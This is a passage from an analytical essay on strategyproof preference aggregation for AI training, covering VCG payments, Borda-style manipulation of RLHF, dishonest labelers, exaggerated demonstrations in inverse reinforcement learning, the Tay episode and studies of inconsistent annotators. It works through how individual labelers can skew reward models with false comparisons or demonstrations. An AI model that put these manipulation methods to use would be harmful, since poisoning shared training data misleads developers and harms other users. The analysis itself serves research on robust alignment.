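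A person with 3 dollars is not of parallel type. While balanced is free, they would pay 3 dollars for cautious, but once balanced costs 2 they can add only 1. (Ma and colleagues assume that utility falls continuously as the payment rises, so a strict limit falls outside their model. Someone who can borrow beyond the limit at a steep cost fits the model and is still not parallel.)

Their main theorem applies when there are at least three alternatives, everyone may have any quasilinear utility, and all but one of the people may also have at least one non-parallel type. It covers deterministic, strategyproof mechanisms that can select any alternative, never pay anyone, and never leave an honest person worse off than if their least favorite alternative were chosen and they paid nothing. The only such mechanisms are *fixed-price dictatorships*, in which one person chooses from a price list that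 nobody's report affects.

This is because person 1's VCG price for *a* over *b* reflects what person 2 gives up. If person 2 is not of parallel type, that amount depends on how much person 2 is paying, which in turn depends on person 1's report. But the prices person 1 faces cannot depend on that report.

The theorem depends on its conditions. If two people are certain to be of parallel type, a weighted VCG mechanism can still work by counting only those two. In some cases, a fixed fee also makes VCG work, but it leaves some honest people worse off than the theorem's conditions allow.

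A second theorem drops the conditions on subsidies and on honest people's losses. It lets a dollar have one of two weights for each person, depending on which alternative wins. This could easily happen with AI, since a dollar matters more to someone if the chosen model puts them out of work. If people may hold any values and any combination of the two weights, fixed-price dictatorships are again the only deterministic strategyproof rules under which every alternative can win. This remains true even when the developer knows both weights and they are almost equal.

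However, both theorems concern exact strategyproofness, and a small departure from quasilinear utility creates only a small incentive to lie. If a dollar's weight is either 1 or 1.01, a person under ordinary VCG can gain at most 1 percent of their honest charge by misreporting their values, which is 4 cents for person 1. The budget limit is more serious because it makes the honest charge impossible to pay.

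### Points instead of money

Ma and colleagues mention points-based currencies and budget limits as sources of utility that isn't quasilinear. The objection about wealth doesn't apply to points, because a developer can give everyone the same number. Giving everyone the same number also determines how much one person's stake counts against another's, much as scaling everyone's rewards does.

If people can use their points for only one decision, they lose nothing by spending them. Everyone then reports the highest values their points can cover, and the developer is again choosing without payments. If points carry over to later decisions, a point is worth what it could achieve there, which depends on how many points the person has left and what those decisions are. Someone with 3 points left is in the same position as person 1 with 3 dollars. The current choice can also change the value of a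 point. A person who fears the permissive assistant will need points more if it wins, because later votes on its safeguards will matter more to them.

Points should work better when people take part in many small decisions, so that no single charge changes the value of their remaining points by much. But choosing the objective of a widely used model is a single large decision. Usage credits that people would otherwise buy behave more like dollars, though they are worth little to people who rarely use the system.

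### Standard RLHF as a vote

Most RLHF involves no payments and is already a kind of vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a developer pools comparisons from people who disagree and fits a single reward model to them, the model ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

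The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose the example also includes a fourth, useless assistant that everyone ranks last. Persons 2 and 3 rank the others permissive, balanced, cautious, and person 1 ranks those three in reverse. If each person compares all six pairs honestly, permissive wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and balanced wins 6. Person 1 can reverse this result with two false answers, by choosing balanced over cautious and the useless assistant over permissive. Balanced then wins 7 and permissive 6. This lie raises the total value, but a lie that helps one person could also lower it.

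Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much harm a single dishonest labeler can do. In their model, each of *k* labelers answers *n* comparisons, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. A dishonest labeler answers as if they had different weights. Suppose labeler 1 values only the first of two features and labeler 2 only the second. Response *a* has 0.5 units of each feature, while *b* has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. A method that maximizes total reward picks *a*. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the method picks *b*, and labeler 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

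In the worst-case example, one response is valuable to all the labelers but one, taken together. A second response is worth almost nothing to anyone, but has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The remaining labeler gains slightly from the second response and claims to care intensely about that feature. The method then chooses the second response, and the group loses nearly all its welfare. This happens because the others' combined preference is no stronger than the strongest preference that one labeler can report. Where many people care strongly, more labelers would have to lie to have the same effect.

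### The price of strategyproof feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every strategyproof method without payments achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of labelers, even with unlimited data. Their proof gives each response its own feature, so that labelers can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance is then a strategyproof voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it either has a dictator or can produce only two responses. A dictator may value their favorite at 1 and their second choice at slightly less, while everyone else values that second choice at 1 and the dictator's favorite at almost nothing. The method then picks the dictator's favorite, for a total welfare of about 1, when the second choice would have given nearly *k*. If the method can produce only two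 responses, both may be almost worthless to everyone.

The appendix extends the proof to methods that use chance, but this part has a gap. It gives each labeler a different favorite and makes the same compromise everyone's second choice, worth nearly as much to them as their favorite. It then assumes that Gibbard's 1978 theorem leaves only lotteries over dictatorships and duple rules. A dictator never picks the compromise, and duple rules will rarely pick it if any of many responses could be the compromise.

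But Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule, including ones that don't give the person in control their favorite. For example, a method could draw a labeler at random and then flip a coin between the two responses that labeler likes best. This is strategyproof, and in the appendix's example it picks the compromise half the time, for about half the best possible welfare. Strategyproofness is also checked in the appendix for only one set of utilities per ranking, while Gibbard's theorem requires it for all of them. The limit may still hold, since the coin-flip method gets only about 1/*k* of the best possible welfare if the compromise is everyone's third choice and the first two differ from person to person. But the current proof establishes the limit only for methods that don't use chance.

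### Medians and majority votes

One way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to restrict the rankings people can hold. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives lie on a line and each person likes an alternative less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Preferences over the original three assistants are single-peaked because nobody ranks balanced last. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median of people's favorites is strategyproof, because someone whose favorite lies to the left of the median can move it only by claiming a favorite to its right, which makes the result worse for them. In the example, the median is permissive, even though balanced is worth 2 dollars more in total, because the median ignores how much people care.

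Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights from their answers, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favorable medians within those margins.

The method assumes that the average feature levels a model can reach form a box, so that the developer can set each feature independently. With exact estimates, the best model has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible of each feature whose median weight is negative. This amounts to a majority vote between two options on each feature, which is strategyproof. The examples behind the 1/*k* limit don't satisfy the assumption, because a model that gives one response more often must give others less often. The assumption also fails when features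 conflict, for example when a model can become more harmless only by becoming less helpful.

With limited data, errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, provided that their comparisons cover the whole range of models that could result. If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average welfare is at most on the order of

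√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. To make the second term small, each labeler must answer many more than *k*²*d* comparisons, up to a constant. With 100 labelers and 10 features, *k*²*d* is 100,000.

The first term also depends on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their mean. This is true for symmetric distributions but not in general for skewed ones. If 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, however many labelers there are. The method then maximizes a feature that lowers average welfare.

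In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) obtain strategyproof rules without the box. They too assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, but they treat a model's use as a series of choices between two responses and add up each person's welfare over these choices. A developer can then settle each choice by a vote in which more support for a response never lowers its chance of being chosen. One such rule is to draw a person at random for each choice and follow their preference.

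Standard RLHF has the same effect as this random draw if labelers answer without noise, the comparisons used in training match the choices the model later faces, and the model chooses at random according to its scores. A false answer then only makes the model more likely to give a response the labeler likes less. In the Borda example, by contrast, the developer deploys whichever alternative scores highest. If honest answers are noisy, labelers can still gain by answering more decisively than their preferences warrant.

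Drawing people at random gives no extra weight to those who care most. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a small group cares strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But they inferred the strength of people's preferences from pairwise choices, which don't separate high stakes from consistent answers, so they could have missed a minority with much more to lose than everyone else.

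## Whether people misreport when an AI infers preferences from behavior

The rules considered so far rely on people to report what they want, and people can report falsely. An AI system could instead learn what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, uses a record of someone's actions to infer which goals would make those actions sensible. If nobody fills in a report, it seems that nobody can lie and that the developer needs no payments to keep people honest.

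Gibbard's theorems cover any procedure that turns people's actions into a choice, so they apply to skipping a song as well as filling in a form. Once people know that a system is learning from them, they can choose their actions to influence what it learns. Misreporting then means acting differently than they would if nothing were learning from their behavior.

A developer may use behavior recorded before anyone knew it would be used, such as old forum posts, which nobody had a reason to distort. That protection is temporary, since people who hear about the first model will write the posts that train the next one. People who know an AI will learn from their behavior may exaggerate to outweigh others who want something different from the same system, which is the problem VCG addresses. They may also distort their behavior when nobody wants anything different, because they want to teach the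 system their own taste and believe that it learns crudely. Some answers express no settled preference, so there is no preference to misreport.

### Exaggerating to outweigh other people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how people outweigh one another when a robot serves several of them and does not initially know what they want. A second workshop paper with almost the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis later that year. A person has no reason to mislead a robot that serves only them, because its objective is their payoff. When the robot serves several people, it maximizes the sum of their payoffs while each person cares about their own, which can give them a reason to mislead it.

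In the basic version, each of *N* people gives one demonstration *τᵢ*, a sequence of actions, and the robot then acts. The robot uses a common kind of learner that describes each demonstration by its feature counts *φ*(*τᵢ*), such as how many hours it spends on each task. The learner assumes that people choose demonstrations with probability proportional to *e*^(*ω*·*φ*(*τ*)), where *ω* is a list of weights on the features, and fits a single *ω* to all the demonstrations together. The best fit makes the robot's expected feature counts equal the average of the demonstrations:

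expected *φ*(robot) = [*φ*(*τ*₁) + … + *φ*(*τ_N*)] / *N*.

This is why such methods are called feature matching, and it tells a dishonest demonstrator what to do. If *φᵢ*\* is what person *i* would like the robot's feature counts to be, person *i* should demonstrate something as close as possible to

*N* *φᵢ*\* − (the sum of everyone else's feature counts).

Suppose two people show a household robot how to divide ten hours a week between cleaning and gardening, and the robot copies the average. Person 1 wants 2 hours of gardening and person 2 wants 6. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot gardens for 4 hours. But person 2 can raise the average to 6 by gardening for all ten hours. If person 1 responds by not gardening at all, the average falls to 5. They would end up giving these same demonstrations whenever person 1 wants less than 5 hours and person 2 wants more, so the demonstrations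 no longer reveal how much gardening either wants.

Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best false demonstration by solving a least-squares problem, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot from manipulation. People's ignorance of each other's demonstrations may protect it better, because the calculation requires everyone else's demonstrations, which one person among thousands rarely knows. But someone with a rough idea of the average can still tell in which direction to exaggerate.

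The incentive also depends on how far people disagree. In a simulation on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues gave one of two people weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on three features. That person did best by being honest when the other cared only about the first feature, which both liked, but did better by taking a misleading path when the other cared only about the third.

### When demonstrations have consequences

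Demonstrating something one doesn't want can be unpleasant in itself. Person 2 has to spend ten hours in the garden to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues add this cost to the person's objective, which becomes

*β* *Rᵢ*(own demonstration) + expected *Rᵢ*(robot's behavior),

where *Rᵢ* is person *i*'s reward and *β* is how much the demonstration matters to them compared with what the robot does afterwards. Giving more demonstrations raises *β*, and using the robot for longer lowers it.

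If *β* is large enough, people again do best by demonstrating honestly. Suppose rewards are whole numbers between 0 and *M*. A person who gives a demonstration that isn't one of their favorites then loses at least *β* and can gain at most *M* by misleading the robot. So if *β* > *M*, no such demonstration can leave them better off, whatever the robot does with it. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition is *β* > *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. Fickinger and colleagues define *M* and *γ* for single steps, but in a task with many steps the bounds hold only if both refer to whole demonstrations, because one false step could change everything the robot does later.

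The lost reward works like a charge for lying, and the objective combines it with the robot's reward at a fixed rate, much as quasilinear utility subtracts money from value. Unlike a VCG charge, this loss depends only on how much the demonstrator dislikes giving the false demonstration, so a person may lose little by telling a lie that greatly harms others. *β* therefore has to be large enough to deter the most profitable lie anyone could tell.

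A smaller *β* still reduces the incentive to misreport. Take three voters and three options, with ties broken at random, and let each voter's values add up to 1. Suppose one of the other voters chooses your second favorite and the other chooses your third. Voting for your favorite then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while voting for your second favorite makes it win. If only the group's choice matters to you (*β* = 0), you gain by switching when your second favorite is worth more than 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this is true for 1/3 of all possible lists of values. If you vote by taking the option yourself, and what you take matters as much to you as the group's choice (*β* = 1), the share falls to 1/9. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, switching gains 0.07 in the vote but loses 0.1 in the demonstration. For any *β*, the same calculation gives a share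 of 1/(3 + 6*β*), which shrinks as *β* grows but never reaches zero, because some people's two favorites are almost equally good.

For most data that train AI systems, *β* is probably small. A programmer who corrects an assistant's code in their own project has to live with the correction, but a labeler who picks the better of two answers faces almost no consequences. A widely used model will also act far more often than anyone demonstrates. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make racist remarks within a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks can get them into trouble. They are probably right, but people also keep many of their honest opinions to themselves at work.

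Another drawback of honest demonstrations is that they reveal only what each person likes best. Of the three people choosing among the cautious, balanced and permissive assistants, nobody would demonstrate the balanced one, although it has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot let each person act repeatedly and reward them only for options they haven't picked before. People who would rather have good things sooner then work down their rankings from the top. An option scores 1 for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third and so on. The robot makes some choices entirely at random and otherwise picks options with probability proportional to their scores. The balanced assistant would be chosen roughly 30 percent of the time. With *m* options, the best possible total value is at most a constant multiple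 of √(*m* log *m*) times what this method achieves on average.

### Teaching a system one's own taste

People change their behavior when they think a system is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Each participant had two five-minute sessions with randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. Separately, half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about what the general public likes.

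Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. (Cen and colleagues' summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages make it 1.8.) The promise of recommendations raised the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0.

The promise is better evidence of strategy than the information about the algorithm. If participants were acting strategically, that information should have mattered most to those who expected something from the algorithm, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. Some participants may have just done what the instructions seemed to ask. That can't fully explain the results, because participants who were told about listening time used 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, even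 though their instructions didn't mention either button.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. The 47 percent figure is rough because the share of free-text answers that ChatGPT classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions. ChatGPT classified another 25 percent of answers as unclear.

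*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found something similar in a survey of 100 American users of TikTok, a short-video platform. Nearly 60 percent said they deliberately acted to shape their feed. Some watched videos they didn't enjoy to get more of the same type, and others avoided videos they enjoyed so as not to "clog" the feed. The respondents were paid survey workers and older than typical TikTok users, so the exact share may differ among other users.

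Haupt and colleagues also explain why people would mislead a platform that shares their interests. In their model, the platform has to guess each user's type from a short period of early viewing. A user with minority tastes may then avoid mainstream videos they would enjoy, so that the platform doesn't mistake them for a mainstream user. The platform can reduce this by promising to ignore mainstream videos when it makes recommendations, but it then loses some information about what people like.

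A developer can deal with this kind of distortion without payments, since users would gladly stop if they trusted the system to infer their preferences correctly. Personal feeds involve little conflict, because one user's punk songs don't prevent another from hearing jazz. Both studies therefore show that people adapt to the learner, but not that they lie to get their way over other users.

### Training an AI that others will face

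Experiments with the ultimatum game come closer to the case of a shared system. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants knew that their responses would train an AI that makes such offers.

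In the first experiment, with 213 participants, those training an AI rejected offers of 3 dollars or less more often than the control group did. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The people training the AI expected to meet it in a later session, so they might have been rejecting low offers to get better ones from it then. A second experiment, with 335 participants, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. However, rejecting an unfair offer could cost a participant at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5 percent of the result of one randomly chosen round.

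Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept behaving as they had during training when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything.

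Both the control group's choices and the others' can reflect true preferences. A person can be willing to take 2 dollars and still want an AI to offer everyone 5. Rejecting the 2 dollars hides the first preference and expresses the second, which is more relevant to how a shared AI should behave. The learner goes wrong only if it treats a rejection meant to teach fairness as an ordinary choice about money.

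People also don't seem to calculate as the theory assumes. In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals made either by them or by other people. Those who would face the AI themselves earned money by accepting low offers during training and could earn more later, when the AI would accept their own low offers. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

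Intuitive distortion still changes what the system learns, and payments designed for people who calculate may not correct it. None of these experiments had people with opposing aims train the same AI, and most participants seem to have agreed that fair offers were better. We still don't know how often people would exaggerate to outweigh others, or by how much. Tay suggests that a motivated minority will do it when they face no penalty.

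### Answers without a settled preference

People who are willing to reveal what they want may sometimes not know it. In *Position*, a paper on the validity of human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Constructed preferences contain some information about a person's values, but another wording of the question might have produced a different answer.

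Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for annotators who gave inconsistent ratings to identical or equivalent items. In one, an annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting from the AI, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 percent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded in different technical terms.

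Such errors would matter less if they canceled out, but the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The verdicts therefore depend on whose ratings are counted, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, which could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. And if the inconsistent annotators are more permissive, removing them gives their views a weight of zero. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

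Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators recognize their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected.

People can miss a swap and still have had a preference. They may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, or trust the page over their memory. Some awareness of the swaps was present in 40 percent of participants. The swaps came after the choice, so the result doesn't mean that 91 percent of ordinary labels are wrong, but it suggests that many of these preferences are weak enough for people to give up without noticing.

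Wu's tests of reward models are also relevant to deliberate lies. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the training labels at random, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, too little to alarm most developers. When 30 percent of the labels were reversed, reversing those on the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest. Annotators are least sure about close comparisons, and a false answer there is hardest to tell from an honest one.

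VCG assumes that each person has a value for every alternative before being asked. Suppose person 1 in the running example values the balanced assistant at $6 when the question stresses what it refuses to do, and at $2 when the question stresses what it allows. With the first answer, the balanced assistant wins with a total of $15. With the second, its total falls to $11 and the permissive assistant wins with $13. Person 1 is sincere both times, so removing the incentive to lie doesn't help, and whoever words the question determines which assistant wins.

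The prospect of a charge might encourage people to think harder about what they want, but in a large group hardly anyone's report changes the outcome, so hardly anyone would pay for a careless answer. A developer could repeat each question in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to find out which values are stable. Where values aren't stable, the mechanism can't determine which answer to count.
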